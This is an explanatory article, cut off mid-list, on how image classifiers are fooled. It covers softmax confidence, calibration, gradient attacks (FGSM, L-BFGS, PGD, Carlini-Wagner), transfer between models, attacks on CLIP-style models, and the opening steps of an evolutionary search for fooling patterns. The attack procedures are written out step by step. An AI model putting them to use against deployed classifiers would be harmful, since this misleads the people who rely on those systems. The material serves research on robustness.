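# Inputs that make image classifiers confidently wrong: gradient perturbations, evolved patterns and unusual object poses

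## How a classifier turns an image into a confidence score

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using a large set of labelled examples. For each picture, the network returns a label and a number between 0 and 1, which researchers call the confidence. Users tend to read the confidence as the probability that the label is right.

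Since 2013, researchers have known how to search for images that a classifier mislabels, often with a confidence close to 1. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the first ones by making barely visible changes to correctly classified images (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced patterns that people can't recognise but that a network labels as familiar objects with near certainty (*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, 2014). Alcorn, Li and colleagues rendered familiar objects, such as a school bus or a fire truck, in poses that a good classifier mislabels (*Strike (with) a Pose*, 2018). All these searches work by changing the confidence or a quantity closely tied to it.

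### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values. A colour picture needs three values per pixel, so a picture of 227 by 227 pixels is a list of about 155,000 values.

Three public collections supply most of the pictures in this field:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels each, with 60,000 for training.
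- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them cat, dog and ship; its sibling CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes.
- ImageNet, in the 2012 version that most papers use, holds about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

The network passes the list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. The class with the highest logit becomes the label.

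A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With k classes and logits z₁ to zₖ, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which makes it positive, then divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the results sum to 1. Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability.

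If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the logits by five, to 10, 5 and 0, keeps the same order and label but raises the top probability to 0.993. Confidence therefore depends on the order of the logits and on their scale, which the formula does not fix.

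Adding a constant, by contrast, has no effect: logits of 102, 101 and 100 give 0.67 again. Only the margins matter, that is, the gaps between the top logit and each of its rivals. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) gives the confidence as a function of the margins alone:

c = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−Δ) over all rivals), where Δ is the margin over a rival

With only one competing class, a logit margin of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993, and a margin of 11.5 gives 0.99999. Beyond that point, the logits can move further apart while the confidence hardly changes. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares an easy CIFAR-100 picture, which the network labelled correctly, with a hard one, for which it ranked the true class 27th. The network's confidence was 1.0 on the easy picture and 0.998 on the hard one. A soft version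 of the highest logit, computed before softmax, was 32.5 for the easy picture and 14.1 for the hard one.

The probabilities sum to 1 for every input, including a picture that belongs to none of the classes. Softmax has no "none of the above", as *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) puts it, so a digit classifier given a photograph of a cat still spreads its whole probability over the ten digits and picks one as the label. The confidence in that label can be low, since ten equal logits would give each digit a probability of 0.1, and a user could set a threshold to reject such answers. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that a threshold on the softmax probability helps somewhat but does not stop fooling images, which are patterns without an object. Adding an "other" class does not solve the problem either, because nobody can collect examples of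 everything else in the world. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) report that their CIFAR-10 network returned a confidence of 1.0 both for a picture from its own collection and for one from outside it.

### Why training enlarges the logits

During training, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class, which is zero when that probability is 1. To determine which way to move each weight, the procedure computes the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change for a tiny change in each weight.

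If the top class in the earlier three-class example is the true one, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a loss of 0.41, while logits of 10, 5 and 0 give a loss of only 0.007, although the predicted label is right in both cases. Wei and colleagues generalize this by splitting the list of logits into a direction, which determines the label, and a length. Once an image has the right label, increasing the length lowers the loss even if the direction stays the same. When they tracked the average length during training on CIFAR-10, it kept rising. It also rose for photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data.

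Mistakes on the training pictures discourage large logits. If the true class in the example had been the second one, the loss would have been 1.41 with the small logits and 5.01 with the large ones. When a network mislabels a fair share of its training pictures, these losses limit how large the logits grow. Modern networks are big enough to label almost every training picture correctly, which removes that limit. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that when a model can separate the data perfectly, cross-entropy has no minimum at finite logits, so gradient descent drives them towards infinity. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (Kallel, Tölle and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result to develop an alternative to the standard loss. In practice, training stops while the logits are still far from infinite, but it keeps pushing them in that direction.

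Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and tracked its error rate and cross-entropy on test images. Late in training, the error rate fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy rose, which means the network became more accurate even as the quality of its probabilities declined.

How much ordinary overconfidence this explains is less settled. Growing margins produce extreme confidence, but *No Free Efficiency* notes that this confidence is not necessarily too high, since accuracy might be very high as well. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) adds that the textbook explanation, too many weights fitted to too few examples, is incomplete. Theoretical work on simpler models finds that calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of weights grows.

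### Calibration and temperature scaling

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Its confidence is too high if it is right less often than that. There is some reason to expect calibration from a network trained with cross-entropy, because the average loss over the whole population of pictures is lowest when the output equals the true probability of each class. But the network is trained on only a finite sample of that population, which it fits almost perfectly. According to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), softmax output has the mathematical form of a probability distribution but is not necessarily the true one.

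The standard measure is the expected calibration error. Test predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Guo and colleagues found errors of 4 to 10 percentage points on most of the datasets they tested. On CIFAR-100, their 110-layer network had an error of 16.5 points, compared with 4.9 for a small network of an older design.

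Guo and colleagues also popularised a remedy, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number T before softmax. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 spreads them further apart. At T = 5, logits of 10, 5 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.993 to 0.67. The order of the logits doesn't change, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. In their tests, temperature scaling cut the calibration error of the CIFAR-100 network from 16.5 points to 1.3, and that of a 152-layer ImageNet network from 5.5 to 1.9. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958.

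One chooses T by minimising cross-entropy on labelled pictures that the network did not train on. The same loss inflated the logits during training, but it can shrink them here because the network misclassifies some of the held-out pictures, and large logits raise the loss on each mistake. There is also little room for overfitting, because T is the only number being adjusted. If the network classifies every held-out picture correctly, the loss again favours larger logits, and the best temperature is zero, which means complete certainty about everything.

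Raw confidence can be extremely high even on ordinary pictures. Ullah and Khojasteh (July 2026), in *ADS-C*, measured how much probability a network leaves for the classes it does not pick, as part of their work on a defence against the copying of commercial classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a network with 92.7% accuracy had a median confidence above 0.99999, and the other nine classes together typically shared less than a millionth of the probability. The median was 0.994 on CIFAR-100, with 71.2% accuracy, and 0.9996 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with 80.1% accuracy.

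Half of the answers could in principle deserve their near-certainty, so the median confidence alone doesn't show that the classifier is miscalibrated. But a well-calibrated classifier would almost never be wrong at this level, making on average fewer than 0.05 mistakes among 5,000 pictures with a confidence above 0.99999.

Not every recent classifier is overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current-generation ImageNet models tend to be underconfident on ordinary pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 9.4 points, while a Vision Transformer with a lower accuracy of 81.8% had an error of only 3.8 points. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), two networks that classify brain scans were also slightly underconfident, and a temperature of about 0.62 corrected them, again without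 changing any labels. Ullah and Khojasteh suggest that stronger models are more overconfident, but they base this on three networks, and the ImageNet results suggest the opposite. It is safer to conclude that whether a model is overconfident or underconfident depends on its particular design and training.

Calibration of either kind offers little protection against images found by deliberate search. It is an average over images like those in the held-out set, and a search only has to find exceptions. Akhavan Attar and colleagues point out that unfamiliar inputs can still receive high confidence after temperature scaling. At T = 5, for example, a search that makes the margins five times as wide restores the old confidence.

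### What the searches start from, change and maximise

Researchers describe an attack by what the attacker knows and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would change with each pixel. Training uses the same calculation, but for each weight. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the results, as a customer of an online service would. The attacker wants one chosen wrong label in a targeted attack and any wrong label in an untargeted one.

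Szegedy and colleagues used a white-box, targeted method. They chose a wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest change to the picture that would produce it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) instead fixed a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any one pixel value may change, and raised the loss on the true label as far as they could within that budget. Their attack was untargeted, meaning that it did not matter which wrong label resulted.

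Nguyen and colleagues used two methods. Their evolutionary method mutates pictures at random and keeps those that score highest for some class. This needs only the network's outputs. Their second method follows the gradient, so it also needs access to the network's internals. Ordinary 3D graphics software does not supply gradients, so Alcorn and colleagues estimated them by rendering the object twice, with one pose setting slightly changed, and measuring the difference in the network's outputs. They also tried random poses.

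| | Small changes to a real image | Patterns that show no object | Familiar objects in unusual poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the result | Adversarial example | Fooling image | Adversarial pose |
| First reported | 2013 | 2014 | 2018 |
| Where the search starts | A picture that the model labels correctly | Random noise, a simple pattern or the average of all training pictures | A 3D model of a known object |
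| What it may change | Every pixel, each by a small amount | Every pixel, by any amount | Six numbers: three for position, three for rotation |
| The right answer | The original label | No label | The object's true label |
| What it maximises | The loss on the true label, or the probability of a chosen wrong one | The probability of a chosen class | The probability of a chosen wrong class |

The row on the right answer matters most for judging confidence. Calling an adversarial example an error assumes that the change was too small to turn the object into something else, which the perturbation budget is meant to ensure. With a fooling image, any label is wrong, and the best a softmax classifier could do is give every class the same low probability. For an unusual pose, the right answer comes from the 3D model rather than from human viewers, so it stays fixed even when the object is so close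 to the camera, or at such an angle, that a person might hesitate too. Alcorn and colleagues report that many, but not all, of the mislabelled renders are recognisable to people.

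## Small changes to a real image, computed from the model's gradients

Anyone who knows a classifier's weights can calculate which small change to a picture will increase the classifier's error the most. The calculation is exact for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow and colleagues began with this case and applied the same idea to deep networks.

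### How tiny changes add up

Take a linear classifier with two classes, and let its score be the logit of the wrong class minus the logit of the right one. The label is right as long as the score is negative. Changing a pixel value changes the score by the size of the change times the weight. If no value may move by more than ε, the attacker does best to raise every value that has a positive weight by ε, and to lower every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each of these changes pushes the score up, and together they raise it by

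ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, and n is the number of pixel values.

The budget limits how far each value can move, but the total effect also grows with the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the score starts at −3, which gives the wrong class a probability of 5%. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the full range. Moving every value by one level raises the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. The score is now 2.9, and the probability of the wrong class is 95%. Moving every value by two levels takes the probability to 99.98%.

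Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by one level, about half of the changes raise the score and the rest lower it, so they nearly cancel out. With weights of equal size, the score typically moves by ε · m · √n, about 0.015 here, while the calculated change moves it 388 times as far.

Real networks also withstand random noise better than calculated changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still labelled 51% correctly. When they instead made calculated changes about a sixteenth as large, the classifier got every digit wrong.

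Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of the altered ones. The limit on the change to each pixel was ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. It had to be much larger than in the example above, partly because an MNIST image has only 784 pixels. They argue that this limit is still fair because MNIST pixels essentially record "ink" or "no ink" and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

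### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel value, but the gradient of the loss, calculated for the pixel values, can stand in for one. The fast gradient sign method treats the network as if it were linear, with the gradient as its weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y is its true label and J is the loss. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves up or down by ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss on the chosen wrong label instead and subtracts the step, which makes that label more likely. Either way, the method needs only one gradient calculation per picture.

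The best-known illustration in this field, from the same paper, shows a photograph of a panda, a pattern that looks like coloured noise, and their sum, which still looks like the original panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network from 2014, labels the original a panda and the sum a gibbon, and it is more confident in the second label. The budget of 0.007 matches the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, after GoogLeNet rescales the pixel values.

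Goodfellow and colleagues also measured error rates and confidence over whole test sets. The models are small by later standards, and the numbers are mainly of historical interest:

| Model | Test pictures | ε | Error rate under attack | Mean confidence in the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (a linear classifier) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
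| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout network is a neural network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. On MNIST, it made fewer mistakes than the linear classifier but was much more confident in them. The perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 is not directly comparable with the others because the images were rescaled first.

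Each unit in a radial basis function network responds only to pictures close to a stored pattern, and the network's outputs need not sum to 1, so they can all be near zero for an unfamiliar picture. The network still misclassified more than half of the perturbed digits, but its confidence was only 1.2% on those mistakes, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Goodfellow and colleagues found deeper networks with this property hard to train. Every version that resisted the attack also had a high error rate on its own training pictures.

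### Looking for the smallest change

The earlier search by Szegedy and colleagues, for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, is hard to carry out exactly, so they replaced it with an easier problem. For a picture x, a wrong label l and a change r, they minimised

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel value within its valid range. The first term penalises large changes, and the second penalises the network for not choosing label l. The number c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the picture hardly changes and keeps its label. If c is too small, the label changes, but so does more of the picture than necessary. The method therefore solves the problem repeatedly with different values of c and looks for the one that gives the closest mislabelled picture. For each value, it uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that estimates the curvature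 of a function from a series of gradients.

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every picture they tried on every network they studied. On AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, the average change over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 levels. They showed a random selection of pictures that the network labelled correctly before the change and "ostrich" after it.

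They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. The limits therefore allow a tiny change to have a large effect, but they don't prove that this happens, because no single change need reach the limit in every layer.

### Repeating the step: projected gradient descent

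One step along the gradient relies on the gradient staying roughly the same over the whole distance. An attacker who doesn't want to rely on this can take smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. The usual version is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the main tool of their study. It works as follows:

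1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, set it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each value to move by up to 8 of the 256 levels and took steps of 2 levels. A value that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so a step that would take it from 107 to 109 ends at 108. An attacker can also run the procedure from several random starts and keep the result that is worst for the classifier.

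The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the budget, so where PGD ends up can depend on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several pictures. The runs ended at clearly different altered pictures, with the changes typically at nearly right angles to each other, but they reached very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that a picture has many adversarial versions, roughly equally bad, and that PGD reliably finds one of them. They conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better, though they can't rule out isolated peaks that gradients don't lead to.

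How much the extra steps help depends on the task. On an ordinary MNIST network, a single step with ε = 0.3 cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. Forcing one particular label out of a thousand is much harder. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried this on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with randomly chosen target labels. The single-step method succeeded for 2% of the pictures, even with any step size allowed, while a repeated version succeeded for 99%, with an average budget of about two and a half levels. A defence that looks strong against the single step may therefore be weak, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that the single step underestimates how badly a network can fail.

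### Choosing how confident the error must be

Gradient attacks can fail even on networks that aren't robust. When a network is almost certain of the right label, small changes in the logits hardly alter its softmax output, so the gradient of the loss on the true label is close to zero and gives the attack little guidance. Carlini and Wagner found that, for one attack objective based on the softmax output, the average gradient was about a millionth at the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example.

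Defensive distillation seemed to protect networks from gradient-based attacks because it made the gradients vanish. It trains a network with the logits divided by a temperature of 100, then removes the division when the network is in use, which makes the logits about 100 times as large as usual. The wrong classes then get probabilities so small that the computer rounds many of them to zero, and the gradients become zero too. Earlier attacks succeeded about 95% of the time on ordinary networks but only 0.5% of the time on distilled ones.

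Carlini and Wagner got around the problem by working with the logits directly. For a target class t, they minimise the size of the change plus a constant times

f(x′) = max( largest logit of any other class − logit of t, −κ )

The first entry is positive while some other class is ahead of the target and negative once the target leads. Lowering f therefore increases the target's lead until it reaches κ. After that, f stays at −κ, and only a smaller change to the picture can improve the total. This attack succeeded on every picture tested, on both ordinary and distilled networks, though the distilled ones required somewhat larger changes. The distilled networks' extreme confidence had kept earlier attacks from using the gradients, but it had moved the pictures little further from the wrong classes.

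The parameter κ sets a minimum margin between the target class's score and the next-highest score, and hence a minimum confidence. At κ = 0, the search can stop as soon as the two scores are equal. If these are the only two likely classes, the confidence is then about 50%. At κ = 10, the confidence is at least 99.96% with ten classes and 95.7% with a thousand. These minimums apply when all the other classes have equal scores, which is the worst case for the attacker.

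The decision boundary is the set of pictures at which the label changes. How far past it an attack ends explains much of the difference in confidence between attacks. The L-BFGS search and the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0 look for the smallest change that alters the label, so they end close to the boundary. DeepFool does too. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes it as an untargeted attack that repeatedly estimates where the nearest boundary lies and steps towards it. When an altered picture is near the boundary, a slight further change may restore the right label, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out.

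The fast gradient sign method and PGD instead use the perturbation budget to raise the loss as far as they can, and usually continue well past the decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack with a high κ also generally produces examples further from the boundary, according to *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022). The confidence of an adversarial example therefore depends on the attacker's objective as well as on the network, so a network that makes low-confidence errors under one attack may make high-confidence errors under another.

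Attacks also differ in how they measure the size of a change. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel value, so a limit on it allows every value to change a little. The L2 distance, which Szegedy and colleagues used, is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, and a limit on it allows a few values to change more if others stay the same. The L0 distance is the number of altered pixels, however large the alterations. Carlini and Wagner built a version of their attack for each distance, and say that none perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. With the L∞ version, they could make a classifier give ImageNet images any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which shifts the value by at most one level.

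### Are networks too linear?

Before 2014, researchers usually suspected that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are so non-linear. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these examples might be extremely rare but close to every point, like the rational numbers, so random testing would hardly ever find one. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that networks behave too much like linear classifiers. They argued that designers choose simple, mostly linear units to make training easier, so small changes to the input add up as they do in a linear classifier.

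Their first evidence was that a method that assumes linearity works well on deep networks, which would be surprising if the assumption were badly wrong. They also moved a picture of a 4 further and further along the direction of the attack and plotted the logits of all ten digits. The logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong labels were stable over long stretches. Carlini and Wagner later used a stronger attack and found that, along the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version, the logit of the target class rose almost in proportion to the distance, with a correlation above 0.9.

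*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the assumption more directly. Many networks use only piecewise linear operations, such as replacing negative values with zero. These operations divide the space of possible pictures into regions, and within each region the logits are exactly linear functions of the pixels. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line crosses between regions. If the linear explanation held in its strictest form, a picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region.

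The line between them crossed many regions, and tended to cross more than a line of the same length in a random direction. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36. Crossing a border matters little if the gradient is nearly the same on both sides, so they also compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the line. The average error was more than 250%. They conclude that the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation is false.

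This refutes the strict version, but not a weaker one. The fast gradient sign method can work even if the gradient varies a lot from region to region, as long as the changes in the score along the path keep adding up in the same direction. The score can rise steadily through hundreds of small bends, which would reconcile the many regions with the nearly straight logits that Carlini and Wagner measured.

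The weaker version of the linearity explanation also has limits. Mądry and colleagues report that for small budgets, one step often finds nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD. As the budget grows, the successful changes align less with the original gradient, and some point against it. Linearity thus helps to explain why one-step attacks work at small budgets. It doesn't account for every adversarial example or explain why the gradient should point towards patterns that mean nothing to a person.

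### Patterns that are real but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns in these perturbations are genuine clues to the right label that people happen not to use. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label just as well.

Their definitions are for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that computes a number from a picture x, adjusted so that its average is zero. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the most harmful change to each picture that the budget allows. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong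 class with a small change.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose another class at random for each CIFAR-10 training picture and made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network would assign the picture to that class. They then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the labels in the new collection look wrong throughout; a clear photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained only on this collection reached good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. What people can see in the training pictures had almost no connection with the labels, so the network must have learned from the adversarial changes, and what it learned also helped it classify unaltered photographs.

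In a second version, a fixed rule determines the new label, so all dog images might be labelled as horses. The visible content now consistently suggests the wrong label, but a network can still learn something useful about ordinary photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and confirmed that the networks classify normal test pictures better than chance.

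Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this establishes one cause and doesn't exclude others. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs. To measure how common they are, they trained one network to attack and four more of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. An adversarial change that also shifts the average output of the other four networks probably affects a feature that all of them have learned, while one that barely changes their output exploits a quirk of the attacked network.

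The two types behave differently after slight cropping, flipping, rotation or recolouring. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95% of the time after such edits. Crawford and colleagues also made examples designed not to fool the other networks, and only 4% of these kept the attacker's label, while 86% went back to the right one. A sizeable share of successful PGD attacks on their CIFAR-10 network were bugs when budgets were very small, but most used shared features when budgets were larger. Crawford and colleagues think that the two types form a continuum. Their measure assumes that networks with the same design learn much the same features, which may not hold everywhere.

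Crawford and colleagues' results also weaken a related claim by Ilyas and colleagues, who reported that ordinary training on a collection they had built to contain only robust features produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with a budget of 8/255, such a network got only 2.0% of attacked pictures right, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. They found that the collection still contained fragile features.

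The feature-based account and the weaker linear account are compatible. Fragile features would explain which directions in the space of images lead the classifier to make mistakes, and small effects adding up would explain why a small change in those directions is enough.

### Why one model's adversarial examples fool another

An attacker who cannot see a network's weights can train a substitute and make adversarial examples for it, which may also fool the original network. Szegedy and colleagues found that this sometimes works. They split the MNIST training digits into halves and trained small networks on each. Adversarial examples made for one network caused an error rate of 26.2% in a network of a different size trained on the same half, and 5.9% in a network of the same size trained on the other half. Random noise of about the same strength caused error rates of 2 to 3%. When they enlarged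 the adversarial changes by roughly half, without recalculating their direction, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Stronger noise still caused error rates below 3%.

Distance from the decision boundary helps explain these numbers. Two networks trained for the same task have similar but not identical boundaries, so an image just past the first network's boundary is often still on the correct side of the second's. Carlini and Wagner tested this by varying κ, using two MNIST networks trained on different halves of the data. Transfer became steadily more common as κ rose from 0 to 20, where it was nearly 100%. An adversarial example that the attacked network misclassifies with high confidence is therefore more likely to fool other networks.

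Networks also tend to agree on the wrong label. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misread an adversarial digit made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Random guessing among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues take this as a sign that both had learned roughly the same linear classifier. But the radial basis function network, which is far less linear, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases, so linearity can't be the whole reason. Another explanation, from Ilyas and colleagues, is that networks trained on similar data pick up the same fragile features. Experiments by Crawford and colleagues support this for networks that share a design. They also show that some adversarial examples don't transfer because those examples rely on quirks of a single network.

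Combining several networks offers little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random settings. The group misclassified 87.9% of adversarial digits designed to fool one member and 91.1% of those designed to fool the whole group. Attackers can also target several models at once. Papernot and colleagues report that an iterative attack of this kind won both the targeted and the untargeted attack competitions at a major machine learning conference in 2017. The attack also used momentum, so each step partly continued in the direction of earlier ones.

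### What people see in the changes

When no pixel value changes by more than one or two levels, people can't tell the altered photograph from the original. The difference between the two usually looks like noise when magnified. This is true even for the classifier that separates 3s from 7s, where the best possible change is the sign of each weight. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person wouldn't recognise this change as related to the two digits.

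Changes that look meaningless may still be related to what people see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features respond to small patterns that occur together with recognisable ones, such as fine details within a larger shape. These details look like noise on their own, but the network has learned them as parts of something meaningful. Other fragile features may respond to accidents of data collection that have no link to the object.

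Experiments with human viewers have given mixed results. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reviews several. One suggests that people can predict how a network will classify an adversarial picture that looks like nonsense. Another found that adversarial examples made for networks also influence people who see them only very briefly. Critics reply that the design of an experiment can make people and networks look as similar or as different as the experimenter likes.

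The budget ε is only a rough guide to what people notice. With ε above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could turn any picture a uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues point out. No classifier could be expected to recognise the original picture from that. Results at large budgets are therefore weak evidence about whether a network sees as people do.

Linsley and colleagues tested more systematically whether successful attacks change the parts of a photograph that people rely on to recognise the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. They compared the attacks with a collection of maps that show these parts. Across all their networks, higher accuracy went with a weaker match. For MixNet-L, a network with 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet, the correlation between the attacks and the human maps was 0.38. For the most accurate network they tested, at 89.6%, it was −0.15, so the attack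 tended to change the parts that people found less important.

### Do newer models resist these attacks?

The same study offers the broadest comparison of ordinary networks. Linsley and colleagues attacked 283 ImageNet models from about a decade of research, using 1,000 photographs and a three-step version of PGD. For each picture, they searched for the smallest L2 budget at which the model's label changed, and they found one for every picture on every model.

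More accurate models required larger changes, with a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and the size of the change. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare them with each other, needed larger changes on average than convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. The most accurate model in the study was about as hard to attack as some networks trained specifically to resist attacks, and the changes to large transformers could be big enough to see. Because the search could increase the allowed size of the change, its perfect success rate doesn't mean that an invisible change fools every model. Improvements in ordinary accuracy had made attacks easier to see but had not stopped them.

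Networks trained in the ordinary way are still vulnerable. In 2026 experiments by Crawford and colleagues, PGD finds adversarial examples for a normally trained network of a familiar design at budgets of a few levels. Ilyas and colleagues predicted this, arguing that networks will learn fragile features as long as those features help accuracy and nothing in training discourages their use.

Many current systems classify pictures by comparing them with text. The model turns a picture into a list of numbers, does the same for a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and measures how similar the picture's list is to each of the others. It usually multiplies these similarities by a large factor, about 100 in CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and uses the results as logits for softmax. With a factor of 100, a difference in similarity of only 0.05 becomes a logit margin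 of 5, which gives 99.3% confidence if there is just one rival class.

Every step from the pixels to the similarities has a gradient, so the attacks in this section apply without modification. The attacker can also choose a target that isn't on the list of classes, by writing a new description and changing the picture to increase its similarity to that description. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which covers openly available models that accept images, describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. If the trend Linsley and colleagues found extends to these models, fooling the larger and more accurate ones will take bigger changes than fooling the networks of 2014 did. But their results give no reason to expect scale alone to make any of them immune.

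## Patterns that show no object but are labelled with near certainty

The attacks in the previous section keep the picture close to a real one. Without that limit, a search can try any possible image and select only for the probability the network gives to the chosen class. Nguyen and colleagues ran such searches on AlexNet, which has a thousand ImageNet classes, and LeNet, a small convolutional network that misreads just under 1% of MNIST test digits. They had hoped that the winning images would look like the chosen classes, but most didn't.

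### One champion for each class

An evolutionary algorithm usually works towards one goal, so a thousand classes would take a thousand runs. Nguyen and colleagues used a version called MAP-Elites, which stores the best image so far for every class, its champion, and improves all the champions together:

1. Pick one of the champions at random.
2. Change it at random to make a mutant.
3. Run the network on the mutant and read off the probability of every class.
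4. Compare each probability with the score of that class's champion. Wherever the mutant scores higher, it becomes the new champion.
5. Return to the first step.

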